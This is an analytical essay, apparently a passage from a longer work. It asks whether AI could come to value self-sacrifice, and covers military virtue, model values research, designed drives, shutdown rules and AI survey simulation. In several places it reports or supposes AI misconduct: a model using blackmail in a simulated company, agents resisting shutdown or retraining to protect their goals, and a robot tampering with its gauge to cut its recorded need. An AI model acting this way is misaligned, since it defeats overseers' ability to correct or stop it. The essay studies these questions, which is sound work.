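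Stewart makes two claims, that machines cannot feel love and that devotion without feeling is unreliable. The comparison with psychopaths weakens the second claim. Psychopaths have nervous systems and the same three billion years of evolution as everyone else, so a nervous system is not enough to make someone's care dependable. Stewart could answer that psychopaths' nervous systems work differently, and he cites brain scans showing less activity in the areas usually involved in empathy. But that would mean dependability comes from how the system works, and nobody has shown that only living tissue can work that way. A trained model's weights also don't change by themselves from one moment to the next, though Stewart is thinking of future systems that can rewrite their own programs. Researchers could test whether such a system keeps its values, even if they had not settled whether it feels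 anything.

### Courage without danger

Military ethicists have already had a version of this dispute about human beings. Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, announced a medal for drone operators that would have outranked the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. The Pentagon cancelled it because of strong objections. Many people felt that operators who killed in complete safety from another continent had not really been at war.

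*War without virtue?* (Sparrow, 2013) defends that feeling. Courage is the ability to face fear and overcome it, so it requires something to be afraid of. An operator thousands of kilometres from the enemy has nothing to fear. Sparrow extends the point to loyalty, which involves being willing to bear risks and make sacrifices for a group or a cause. Operators may sacrifice their time by working long hours for the air force, but so do employees of ordinary companies. Operators also have few chances to develop courage and loyalty, since people acquire and keep virtues by exercising them.

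The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick objected that there are other things to fear than bodily injury. Sparrow largely accepts this in *Drones, courage, and military culture* (2015). Two studies had found that drone operators had mental health problems, including symptoms of post-traumatic stress, about as often as pilots of manned aircraft. An operator who refuses an order to fire on people he believes are civilians may also lose his career. Sparrow now grants that operators can be courageous and denies only that their courage is especially "martial", because medics and chaplains face similar psychological risks. He also notes that if refusing to kill takes the most moral courage, the bravest people may be conscientious objectors, who never go to war.

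Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, think even this view of courage is too narrow. They argue that soldiers have always had to overcome whatever stops them from helping their comrades, and that physical danger is only one such obstacle. Norman Dixon, a psychologist who served as a lieutenant in the Second World War, observed that most men fear death less than disgrace.

Rebera and Wood also draw on the war in Ukraine. In 2023, Ukrainian drone pilots chased a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, up and down his trench until he raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but held back, and after a brief discussion their officers decided to take him prisoner. "I still felt sorry for him," one pilot said. This is good evidence that drone pilots can feel compassion for someone they see only on video, but it is an example of mercy, not courage. They also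 point out that Ukrainian drone pilots work so close to the front that they are at almost constant risk of being killed. That corrects the picture of drone pilots working safely in air-conditioned rooms, but it doesn't show that courage is possible without danger.

Dixon's observation is more useful for thinking about machines. If people will risk death to avoid disgrace, they have more at stake than their bodies, including their standing with others and their idea of who they are. Premise 1 still holds, because disgrace is a loss, but the part of premise 2 about a vulnerable body looks too narrow.

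Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, worries instead that soldiers will lose their moral skills if machines make the decisions through which soldiers used to practise them. She doesn't argue that courage requires personal risk. She cites Aristotle's three conditions for a virtuous act: the agent must know what it is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character. None of these refers to a body. But to make a sacrifice, a machine would still have to choose to bear a loss for someone else's sake, and the robot soldiers Vallor describes would not obviously do so. Their supporters recommend them partly because they would have no fear. A robot that puts no value on its own survival has nothing to overcome when it walks into gunfire and, unless it values something else that it might lose, nothing to sacrifice.

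### Does a stake have to be felt?

Premise 1 is therefore worth keeping, because an agent with no stake in what it gives up isn't sacrificing anything. Premise 2 is more doubtful. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, argue against such requirements in general in *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, from If Anyone Builds It. They point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and that the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without thinking the kinds of thoughts he had. They argue that people who don't understand how something works tend to assume that biology's way of doing it is the only way.

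The analogy with flight and chess was made about intelligence, and it is harder to apply to sacrifice. People judge flight and chess by results. If they judged sacrifice the same way, a guided missile would count as making one, because it is destroyed when it hits its target. The analogy works only if a machine could also have a stake by some means other than the human one.

Seth distinguishes between simulating rain and playing chess. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm, because rain is partly a matter of what it is made of, but a computer that plays chess really is playing chess, or at least a version of it. In the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a reader replying to Seth gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really does add. A machine that only computes can have a stake if having one is like adding, but not if it is like being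 wet.

Simulated rain makes nothing wet, and simulated pain may well hurt no one for the same reason. Having a goal seems closer to addition, which a computer really does even when it is simulating it. A chess program that loses its queen usually has a worse chance of winning, whether or not it feels anything. Sometimes it gives up the queen deliberately because it has found a forced checkmate, which players call a queen sacrifice. But the program's only goal is to win, and giving up the queen helps it win, so by its own standard it has lost nothing and the move is really an investment.

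Arieva's choice was different because she valued more than one thing. If she had died and Kyiv had been saved, the city's survival would not have given her back her own future. An agent with a single goal can only invest. To make a sacrifice, it would have to value at least two things for their own sake and give up one for the other. This requirement does not include feeling. Natural selection gave people many motives, and a machine would need something similar, whether from training or design.

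A defender of premise 2 can reply that this standard for having something to lose is too easy to meet. A thermostat has a target temperature, and opening a window moves the room away from it, but nobody thinks the thermostat has lost anything. Adding a second target for humidity wouldn't change that. A stricter standard could require an agent to plan ahead, recognise threats to what it values, and find new ways to protect it when the old ones fail. That would exclude the thermostat, but agents can have these abilities to different degrees, and philosophers have not agreed how much is enough.

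Stewart imagines a conscious, enormously intelligent machine that knows its operators are about to erase it. It might regret this, take "active and desperate measures" to prevent it, and plead for mercy. He says erasing it could be a great loss but would not be immoral, because a machine without a nervous system can't understand the tragedy of death. He therefore accepts that a machine could be strongly disposed to protect its existence, but denies that its existence matters morally. Someone could agree with him about the morality and still say that the machine had something to give up.

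Premise 2 is thus plausible if a stake means a loss that the loser suffers, but false if it means a loss to what an agent values and acts to protect.

### Building a machine that can be hurt

Man and Damasio reply most directly to premise 3 by proposing to build vulnerable machines. Metal robots, Science News notes, aren't harmed by mosquito bites or paper cuts. A robot made of soft materials full of electronic sensors could detect and repair a cut in its skin that threatened its insides. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks to find patterns, would let the robot connect outside events with changes in its own state. It could then learn which situations were dangerous and devise its own ways of avoiding them. Man and Damasio think such machines would have equivalents of feelings.

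Seth would probably want more than sensors and repair routines, since they don't make a robot continually produce its own parts, as a cell does. Yet he doesn't insist on carbon, and he allows for artificial consciousness in machines that are "in some relevant sense alive". Some of his critics doubt that he can defend even this limit. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and concludes that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. Stewart is therefore unusual in defending premise 3 for every machine anyone could manufacture.

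A vulnerable robot would have something to lose, but it might be less willing to sacrifice it. Man and Damasio want intelligent machines to have self-preservation as an overarching goal, and such a machine would run from a burning house. They therefore pair the rule that robots should feel good with a second rule, that they should feel empathy, and they require a link between a robot's own feelings and those of others.

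Some simple arithmetic shows how this might lead to a rescue. Suppose that burns would make the robot feel worse by *c* units, that saving a trapped child would spare the child *b* units of suffering, and that the robot feels a fraction *e* of whatever the child feels. It goes in when

*eb* > *c*

If the burns would cause the robot 10 units of suffering and the child would suffer 100, the robot needs to feel more than a tenth of the child's suffering to outweigh the burns. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with empathy in place of relatedness.

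But a robot that only wanted to feel better could more easily walk away until it no longer heard the child. The obligatory link doesn't prevent this, because it passes on only the distress that the robot can detect. The robot has to want the child to live, not just to stop feeling the child's pain. A rule about feeling good also doesn't determine how bad certain death is, because a destroyed robot feels nothing. Someone would have to add that value, or the robot would have to learn it.

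Science News compares the proposal with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and protect itself, in that order. Under these laws, the robot would always go into the fire to save the child, but it would go because its makers had ranked its survival last. The sacrifice would be the robot's own only if it had come to value the child's life in itself.

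### What an AI could lose

Language models have no bodies to injure, and the argument seems strongest because they can survive damage. Seth explains this with a distinction from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others. Conventional computing is "immortal" because a program gives the same result on any suitable hardware and outlasts any particular machine. Keeping it that way requires constant error correction, which takes energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way. If they compute at all, their computations are probably "mortal", or inseparable from the tissue that performs them.

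Destroying a server doesn't destroy a model whose weights are stored elsewhere. But the model may still have something to lose, depending on what it values. For example, a charity might use a language model as an agent to protect a river, and training might have led the agent to value the river's salmon for their own sake.

Suppose a volunteer closes a chat in which an agent was drafting an objection to a dam. The model computes each reply from the text so far, and its weights haven't changed, so if the volunteer reopens the chat a year later, the agent can continue as if no time had passed. Closing the chat is therefore more like a pause than a death. If someone has deleted the text, the draft is gone, along with anything the volunteer told the agent. That loss could still matter to the agent if the deadline for objections has passed.

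A salmon charity runs ten copies of an AI agent, each keeping its own notes. At noon an operator deletes one copy whose notes were last backed up at nine. Three hours of notes are lost, and the other nine copies carry on. If the agent cares only about the salmon, it has lost very little, and agreeing to the deletion would hardly be a sacrifice. If it also cares whether this particular instance continues, it has lost that completely. People don't usually have to decide which of these they care about, because they have no copies. Developers can't assume that a trained agent would decide the way that seems natural to them.

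**Deleted weights.** If the charity erases every copy of the weights, nobody can start the agent again. Training a new model on the same data would produce a similar one, but not an identical one, because ordinary training involves chance. Deletion is therefore the closest equivalent of death. The salmon might survive, as Kyiv might have survived without Arieva, but the agent could no longer help them. If someone found a forgotten backup, the deletion would become another pause, so an agent's willingness to accept deletion shows little unless experimenters know whether it believes that a backup exists. Developers could also make an agent mortal without giving it a living body, by keeping its weights on one machine and never copying them.

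**Changed values.** A hydropower company takes over the charity and retrains the agent to support dams. The agent keeps its notes, its name and most of its abilities. By its old values, this is worse than deletion, because the river has lost a defender and gained a capable opponent, but by its new values nothing is wrong. People sometimes face a similar threat. The believers who refused to deny God for money were protecting what they valued, although nobody had threatened their lives. A machine that resembled a devoted actor might resist retraining more strongly than it resisted deletion.

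Retraining also allows a sacrifice that people can hardly make on purpose. If the company offered to leave the other nine copies alone, one copy might volunteer to be retrained for the sake of the salmon, knowing it would then stop caring about the salmon.

Sacrifice need not involve anything like death. A person can give up a livelihood, and the agent could spend its entire computing budget helping another charity's agent save a forest, leaving its own river undefended for a month. In each of these cases, the agent loses something only because it values the salmon, the forest or its own continuation. A model that values nothing has nothing to lose, even if someone erases every copy of it. But that depends on the model's motives, and having or lacking a body doesn't settle what those are. Experiments with AI agents can at least test how they act when they face such losses.

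### What the argument rules out

If all three premises are true, they rule out only one of the three ways a machine might reproduce human willingness to sacrifice. A machine might still predict who will make a sacrifice, since a forecaster needs no stake in the outcome. Haugeland might say that a machine that doesn't care will misunderstand people and so forecast badly, but researchers can check that by scoring its forecasts.

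The argument also doesn't rule out imitation, since a machine could convince people that it was brave without having anything to lose. Duck of Minerva's *Do Battle Droids Dream of Electric Medals?* (2012) discusses the claim that robots could never replace people as sacrifices for the nation, because only people can choose to be brave. It argues that this claim would constrain governments only if people believed it. Military bloggers were already enjoying an anonymous satirist's essays, written in the voice of a misunderstood drone with hurt feelings, so imagining a robot hero might not be difficult.

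The argument does apply to the third sense, in which the machine has a willingness of its own. How much it rules out depends on premise 2. If only felt losses count, a machine without feeling can't make a sacrifice, however consistently it gives up things it values for the sake of others. It could still have a stable tendency to give them up, and an opponent who threatened to delete it would have to deal with that tendency whether or not the machine felt anything.

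## How such motives might be learned or built in

A machine might become willing to give things up for others by imitating human text, by being trained later towards a particular character, or by learning from a reward that its designers define. Developers already use imitation and character training on the leading language models, though not to make them self-sacrificing.

### Stories of heroes

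Language models are trained on text that includes memoirs, sermons, obituaries and war novels. From it they at least learn to predict how heroes, martyrs and parents talk and what they tend to do next. Given a story about a mother on thin ice who can save either herself or her son, a model will usually have her save her son.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Heylighen (2026) argues that models absorb people's values along with their knowledge. He defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. Writers use these criteria when they decide what to write, so a model that learns which continuations are probable also learns the criteria. For example, he says a model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write that it is wrong or evil, and almost never that it is a type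 of motor sport.

He thinks models couldn't work otherwise. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, and no computer could score them all. A model considers only continuations similar to what people would plausibly write, which depends partly on their values.

A language model that writes a mother saving her son has learned something about how mothers act in stories, which doesn't show that it shares her motive. The same model will have a deserter run away if it is asked to continue his diary. Its training text is also a skewed sample of human conduct, because people who ran away seldom write memoirs about it and obituaries praise the dead. A model may therefore learn how people talk about sacrifice better than how often they make sacrifices.

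Heylighen says models have "acquired preferences" but lack "inherent values". Like Seth, he starts from the need of living things to keep rebuilding themselves. Evolution gave animals internal checks that act before a mistake kills them, such as the bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry. He thinks these checks make an animal's values persist, while a model's preferences operate only when a prompt activates them. The previous section covers the dispute over whether lasting values need a living body.

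He is too confident about how well the acquired preferences work. He says public texts are very unlikely to include criminal plans, but crime novels and court reports are full of them. In Sofroniew and colleagues' simulated company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs without any adjustment. Unethical continuations can be fairly common when the situation suggests them.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

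Heylighen presents his account as a reply to *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2012). Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have enough memory for complicated motives, or a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

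Heylighen says Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together. That may be true of how they learn, but Bostrom's claim is about which agents are possible. Most people who learn Latin also pick up some Roman history, but it is possible to know either without the other. Bostrom also says that a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being easy to build.

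Heylighen's second argument, which would damage the thesis if it worked, is that an agent that judged everything by one fixed goal could never cope with the real world because it would have to examine an impossible number of sequences of events. Living things avoid this by having many partly conflicting values, each of which picks out what matters in a particular situation. Yet an agent with one goal could use learned shortcuts to find a few promising plans, then use its goal to choose among them. Chess programs do roughly this. Heylighen puts the number of possible sequences in a game at about 4 × 10⁸⁸, and programs whose only goal is to win still beat the best human players. He could fairly answer that chess has fixed rules and the world doesn't, but that would only show that the world is harder for such an agent, not that it could never cope.

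Bostrom's practical expectations have held up less well than his thesis. He wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Training on text has since made it easy to produce a system that at least expresses human-like values in most conversations.

If Bostrom's thesis is right, greater intelligence won't make a machine either selfish or devoted to anyone. A very capable agent could value a comrade's survival above its own, depending on how developers trained it.

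### Training a character

Developers can give a model a more settled character by writing a description of that character, fine-tuning the model on conversations that match the description, and then rewarding further answers that fit. Some also provide a "constitution", a written set of principles for the model to take into account. The aim is for the model to act in character without a prompt telling it to. A developer who wanted a self-sacrificing agent could reward it each time it gave its computing budget to another agent with a more important task.

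An agent rewarded in training for making sacrifices need not make them to get the reward, just as parents don't love their children to have more descendants. The agent may not want the reward or even know about it.

The main difficulty is that several motives can earn the same reward in training. An agent that hands over its budget may value the other agent's task, value approval, or have learned to say yes when asked for its budget. Heylighen compares this kind of problem to teaching to the test, which raises pupils' marks but may not improve their understanding.

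Two recent experiments are relevant to how a model comes to express values, though neither trained a model to have a new character. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), Yehudai, Rozen and Gera used prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". They drew on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, go together, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and achievement, conflict. They gave seven models seven psychological tests, with more than five million questions in all.

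On the main values questionnaire, a model rated how much it resembled each of several fictional people. Yehudai and colleagues mapped which values rose and fell together across the answers and compared this with a map made from human answers. A perfect match would score 1, and the models averaged between 0.74 and 0.87. Up to 53 per cent of people have no single dominant value, and using a model with no value prompt to represent them raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.83. The links between values and behaviour, such as which charities people with particular values support, also resembled those in human studies, but less closely, with an average correlation of 0.59.

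These scores show that models have learned which values people tend to combine. They are weaker evidence that a model can hold a value, because the prompts came from Schwartz's own descriptions and one of the main tests was his own questionnaire. The maps also don't show how much someone would give up for a value. Someone who would die for a neighbour and someone who would spend an hour helping one could have the same pattern of values. One of the tests was a charity game in which the model had to choose between self-interest and giving, but it lost nothing by giving.

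### The model's own values and the prompt's

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to see whether the values a model expresses unprompted work the same way as values induced by a prompt. They call the unprompted values intrinsic and assume the model learned them in training.

Researchers took 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected a model's answers, first with no instructions about values and then with one of 500 prompts telling it to prioritise a particular value. Another model then sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value.

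As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Han and colleagues studied most, each list has 3,584 numbers. They averaged these lists over the answers that expressed a value and subtracted the average for those that didn't. The result is a direction, which they could add to the model's internal numbers to push the model towards the value. They made one direction from the unprompted answers and another from the prompted ones. They also removed from each direction whatever it shared with the other, to see if the remainder still had an effect.

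The table gives the average rise in the model's score for the target value, across ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Open answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, with the overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, with the overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted and intrinsic directions both worked, and they overlapped. The overlap seems to carry the meaning of the values, since the shared parts of the ten directions formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. After the researchers removed the overlap, the prompted direction kept most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the intrinsic direction lost most of its effect. In open answers, the two differed little.

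The extra part of the prompted direction was similar for all ten values, so it can't be mainly about any one of them. Strengthening it also made the model follow instructions better on a task unrelated to values, translating sentences with a required grammatical gender. Han and colleagues conclude that a prompt adds a general push towards compliance. So if a user tells a model to be a devoted volunteer, some of its devotion is probably obedience, and a test of sacrifice has to rule that out along with other explanations.

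The intrinsic direction was tied less closely to the obvious vocabulary. When the researchers used it to push the model towards achievement, common words in the answers included "work" and "project", whereas the prompted direction produced "achievement" and "goals". Some internal units specific to the intrinsic direction responded to descriptions of effort and setbacks even when nobody had mentioned achievement. This is a little closer to how values work in people, who notice a chance to act on a value without hearing it named.

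Pushing a model along these directions changed its choices as well as its words. In a benchmark that records how often models seek power or behave unethically, pushing towards power increased both behaviours and pushing towards benevolence reduced both. But the researchers caused these changes, and "intrinsic" means only that the model sometimes expresses a value without being told to. A model could have an intrinsic direction for benevolence and still give benevolence lower priority than finishing its task.

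### Drives that designers choose

Designers could also build in a drive without using human examples. *The Road to Wanting*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI risk, treats a thermostat as one of the simplest devices that behave as if they want something, here a temperature between 70°F and 74°F. A designer can give a learning agent a similar target and reward it for getting closer.

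Suppose a robot works best when its battery is at 80 per cent, and its designer also wants it to look after a second robot. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are their charges, the designer could define the robot's need as

*D* = (80 − *h*₁)² + *w*(80 − *h*₂)²

and reward it for every fall in *D*. The weight *w* is how much the other robot's shortage counts. Squaring the shortages makes a large one matter much more than a small one. If the first robot is at 80, the second is at 20, and no charge is lost in transfer, the first robot minimises *D* by giving away

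60*w*/(1 + *w*)

points of charge. With a weight of 1 it gives 30 and both end up at 50. With a weight of 0.25 it gives 12.

If falling below 25 breaks the robot permanently, it will go that far only when it gives more than 55 points, which requires a weight above 11. The designer can therefore choose in advance how much the robot will bear for its companion. But the robot is still making a trade, not refusing to make one, and anyone who can read its code can calculate the terms.

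The robot also depends on accurate gauges. *The Road to Wanting* points out that a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F will keep running the heater, without detecting a fault, even though the reading never rises. Similarly, if the second robot's gauge sticks at 20, a robot that has a weight of 1, transfers charge a point at a time and learns nothing from the lack of progress will go past 50 and run itself down below 25, destroying itself for a companion that was already at about 75 per cent. A cleverer robot might notice the fault, but it might also notice that tampering with the gauge is the easiest way to make the recorded need disappear.

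Loyalty to a friend is harder to build in than a drive to look after one machine's battery. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to work out how evolution did it. He divides the brain into a part that learns almost everything during life, including the cortex, and an older part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose inborn circuits supply rewards. A child's cortex eventually learns what it means for a friend to be in pain. But genes can't attach a reward to that idea beforehand, because the place where a particular brain will store it isn't fixed in advance.

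Byrnes suggests that the inborn circuits can detect when someone is thinking about another person. Thinking about that person brings on a faint version of what they seem to feel, and the circuits make this feeling pleasant or unpleasant, depending partly on whether the person is a friend or an enemy. Over the years, people would learn from these small rewards to care how their friends are doing. He also proposes a related drive to win the approval of people one admires. Engineers could try to include similar circuits in an AI that learned the way the brain does.

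This is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has built a capable AI system on it. It improves on a robot that is distressed only by what it can hear, since leaving the room doesn't stop a person from thinking about a friend. But an agent might learn to avoid the thought, as people sometimes do with suffering they feel unable to relieve. The same circuits would bring back the problem of parochial altruism, because a drive that makes a friend's pain unpleasant can make an enemy's pain enjoyable. And an AI with human drives wouldn't have a human childhood, so its designers couldn't assume that it would attach those drives to the same people and causes.

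### Accepting shutdown is a different disposition

Developers today are more interested in machines that stop when told. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026) for consultation. According to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026), the code's overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI. The draft was not yet part of any model's training, but Microsoft planned to revise it towards the end of the year and use it to guide models from 2027.

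Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that Microsoft's draft rules bar its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (in Ukrainian), reports a broader clause that forbids deception, collusion or any other means of escaping control that would leave authorised people unable to direct, change or switch off a model.

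An AI agent that lets its operator shut it down can look selfless without giving anything up, if it doesn't care whether it continues. Bostrom notes that designers could make agents that place no value on their own survival for its own sake. He adds that such agents would still usually have a reason to survive, because they can do more for their goals if they are running. For example, an agent piloting a rescue boat in a flood loses something by being shut down if it wants to save people, even if it is indifferent to its own existence.

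The agent's designers could remove that reason too. If the agent expects to rescue 40 people by staying on, they could make being switched off count for as much as 40 rescues, so that it would lose nothing by its own scoring. Or they could train it to obey the shutdown order whatever it lost. Then the loss might be real, but the agent would be accepting it because of a rule, and perhaps not for anyone's sake.

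A truly self-sacrificing agent might be worse at accepting shutdown. If it would wreck itself to reach a child on a roof, it would have a strong reason to ignore an operator trying to switch it off on the way. An agent trained on Microsoft's rule would stop and leave the child to someone else. People can be both self-sacrificing and willing to stand down, as Arieva was. When the military asked her to leave the territorial defence force, she left and then found another way to help. The draft code would presumably let a model look for another way to help only within limits that its operators accept.

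Bostrom also gives a reason why an agent like the one protecting the salmon might resist retraining more than deletion. He argues that for software that can be copied, keeping its goals matters more than keeping any particular copy running, because a successor with the same goals can carry on the work. Microsoft's clause covers changing a model as well as switching it off, so a developer following it would have to train against some of the stubbornness that devotion requires.

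### Would the motive hold?

Even a motive that works throughout training may fail in a situation unlike anything in training. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a pessimistic essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's companion site, argues that human drives are only one way of doing useful mental work. People explore because they are curious, but a machine could instead calculate how valuable new information is likely to be. Similarly, a chess player can protect pawns without being fond of them, and may play better for it. The essay extends this argument to honour, friendship and duty to one's parents. It claims that a machine that started without "some seed of care" for such things wouldn't grow to care about them, and that one that started with a drive might replace it with something more efficient.

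The argument is stronger for curiosity than for devotion. Curiosity is useful for many other goals, so a machine with those goals could do without it. Someone who loves a friend for the friend's own sake isn't using that love to get something else, so no calculation could replace it more efficiently. In the essay's own example, a machine that wants only to make titanium cubes would refuse to start valuing happiness, because it would foresee making fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a machine that valued a friend's life would refuse to stop valuing it, because it would foresee that the friend would be less safe.

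The disagreement is largely about whether training can give an AI the beginnings of such motives. Heylighen thinks an AI can learn many human values from text, and that having many values keeps it from going to extremes because each limits the others. That balance would make an AI less likely to sacrifice everyone else to make paperclips, but it could also make self-sacrifice harder to reproduce, because a devoted actor does go to extremes and one value must consistently outweigh the others. According to the companion site, designers could give an AI human-like values if they knew how, but developers racing to build smarter systems are very unlikely to do so by luck.

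Testing can only partly show whether an agent will stand by its value. If the agent does so in all of 10,000 randomly chosen test situations, its true failure rate in situations of that kind is probably below about 3 in 10,000. But this estimate assumes that future situations come from the same mix as the tests, so it puts no limit on the failure rate for threats the developers never thought to include. The cases that matter most in a war are likely to involve such threats.

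Developers can at least check whether an agent is following a script by disrupting its task and seeing whether it adapts. *The Road to Wanting* describes how the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, repeating this some forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Both wasps would have looked equally purposeful if Fabre had not moved the crickets.

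An agent that has learned only what heroes do may repeat the same routine even when the situation changes. More capable agents may do better, according to the essay, because flexible pursuit of a goal overcomes more obstacles than a fixed routine, so training on varied tasks tends to favour it. But an agent can pursue approval as flexibly as it pursues a comrade's safety. The two motives lead to different actions only when saving the comrade would bring blame or when nobody would ever find out, and developers would have to include such cases in training deliberately.

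## How well AI estimates the values of real populations

Even an AI system with no motives of its own could help find out what people will fight for. Atran's team did this by questioning fighters in person with a tablet, which is slow and dangerous, and an enemy army won't allow it. An AI system might instead look for signs of devotion in what people write, answer a survey in their place, or forecast what they will do without considering their state of mind.

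### Reading fusion from writing

*Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (Wright, An and Ahn, 2025) describes a program that estimates from a piece of writing how fused its author is with a group or value. The essays came from 871 people recruited online, who spent six to eight minutes writing about their country, religion or university. The same people had rated statements such as "I am one with my country", and the program uses each essay to predict its writer's average rating on a scale from 1 to 7.

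The program relies on the idea that a fused person uses words for the self and words for the group almost interchangeably. It blanks out every word for the group, and a language model trained to fill gaps gives a probability for each word that might go there. The program then scores how well "I", "me" and similar words would fit:

*S* = (1/*M*) Σ Σ √*P*(*w*)

Here *M* is the number of blanks and *P*(*w*) is the probability of word *w* at one of them. The program adds up the square roots of these probabilities for all the self words at all the blanks, then divides by *M*. It then blanks out the self words, tries group words in their place, and calculates a second score in the same way. It combines the two scores, *a* and *b*, as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the result is 0.16, well below their average of 0.25, so a writer scores high only if the words fit in both directions.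 For another measure, the program tries family words in place of the group's name. It combines these measures with other features of the text to estimate the questionnaire score. On essays of the same kind that it was not trained on, its errors were 25 per cent smaller than those of human raters.

Wright, Lane and Shults (2026), in *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence*, tested the program on different people and a different kind of writing. Religious people in the United Kingdom and Singapore wrote about a conversion or a renewal of faith, and 85 of them also answered the fusion questionnaire. Because some wrote almost nothing, the researchers tried several minimum lengths, which left between 21 and 58 people. The rank correlation between the program's scores and the questionnaire's was between 0.31 and 0.55, where 1 means both put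 people in the same order and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. In interviews with 33 Singapore churchgoers, the correlation was 0.37.

These results are better than chance but imprecise. The correlation rose as the researchers excluded shorter texts, so the highest figures come from the fewest people. A correlation of 0.55 among 20 to 25 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. The program's estimates differed from the questionnaire scores by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. An older index that counts words did almost as well on the full church interviews, with a correlation of 0.36, but failed everywhere else.

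The researchers scored 18 manifestos, most of them by people who had committed attacks. The four whose writers were avenging personal grievances, such as bullying or dismissal, showed about as much fusion as the ideological ones, with a slightly higher median. The researchers had expected them to show less, because someone with no cause or group should have nothing to be fused with. Wright and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of attacker are fused in different ways. Ideologues write about their group as family, while the aggrieved describe other people as extensions of themselves.

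That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it rests on four documents. A simpler possibility is that the program responds to something other than fusion, such as how much a writer dwells on himself. Nobody could check this by giving these writers the questionnaire.

All three researchers work for CulturePulse, the company that paid for the study. Lane is its chief executive, Shults its chief research officer and Wright an intern. They recommend the program to social media companies and security agencies as a way to find potentially violent users. The program's code is public, so researchers without a stake in the company can test it.

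A correlation of 0.3 or even 0.5 is far too weak to predict whether a particular soldier will stay at his post. It might still help to compare two brigades, because errors about individuals partly cancel out over thousands of letters. But they cancel only if the program makes the same kinds of error about both brigades, which is doubtful if one of them writes under censorship or in another language. The manifestos all came from people already known for violence or extreme views, so they can't show whether a high score predicts who will act.

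### Answering a survey in people's place

A simulated respondent is a language model answering in place of a surveyed person. A researcher writes a persona prompt describing a real respondent, such as a 58-year-old woman in a Polish village who left school at 16, then adds a survey question with its scale and asks the model for a number. After repeating this for thousands of respondents, the researcher can compare the simulated averages, spread and individual answers with the real ones.

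Without a persona, models answer like people in rich Western countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) placed model answers on a standard map of the world's values, with axes running from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. When Google's Gemma 4 was asked to answer as a typical person, its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries. Telling it to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's position, but not all the way.

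Where a company is based makes little difference to whose values its models reproduce. For *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that thousands of Chinese and American people had answered. All twenty models answered more like the Americans. On ethical questions from the World Values Survey, which covers most of the world, the tilt toward American answers was only about a tenth smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona reduced the tilt only slightly. One of the questionnaires includes loyalty, which Chinese participants rated highly, so the bias could affect estimates of what people would give up for their country.

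The bias also exists within countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models' own answers with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated respondents and of people in more Western countries. If an army recruits mainly from poor districts, a model's own answers will be a particularly bad guide to its soldiers' views. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found the same main patterns of unequal accuracy in a second international survey, so one survey's choice of questions does not explain them.

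### What the model does with a persona

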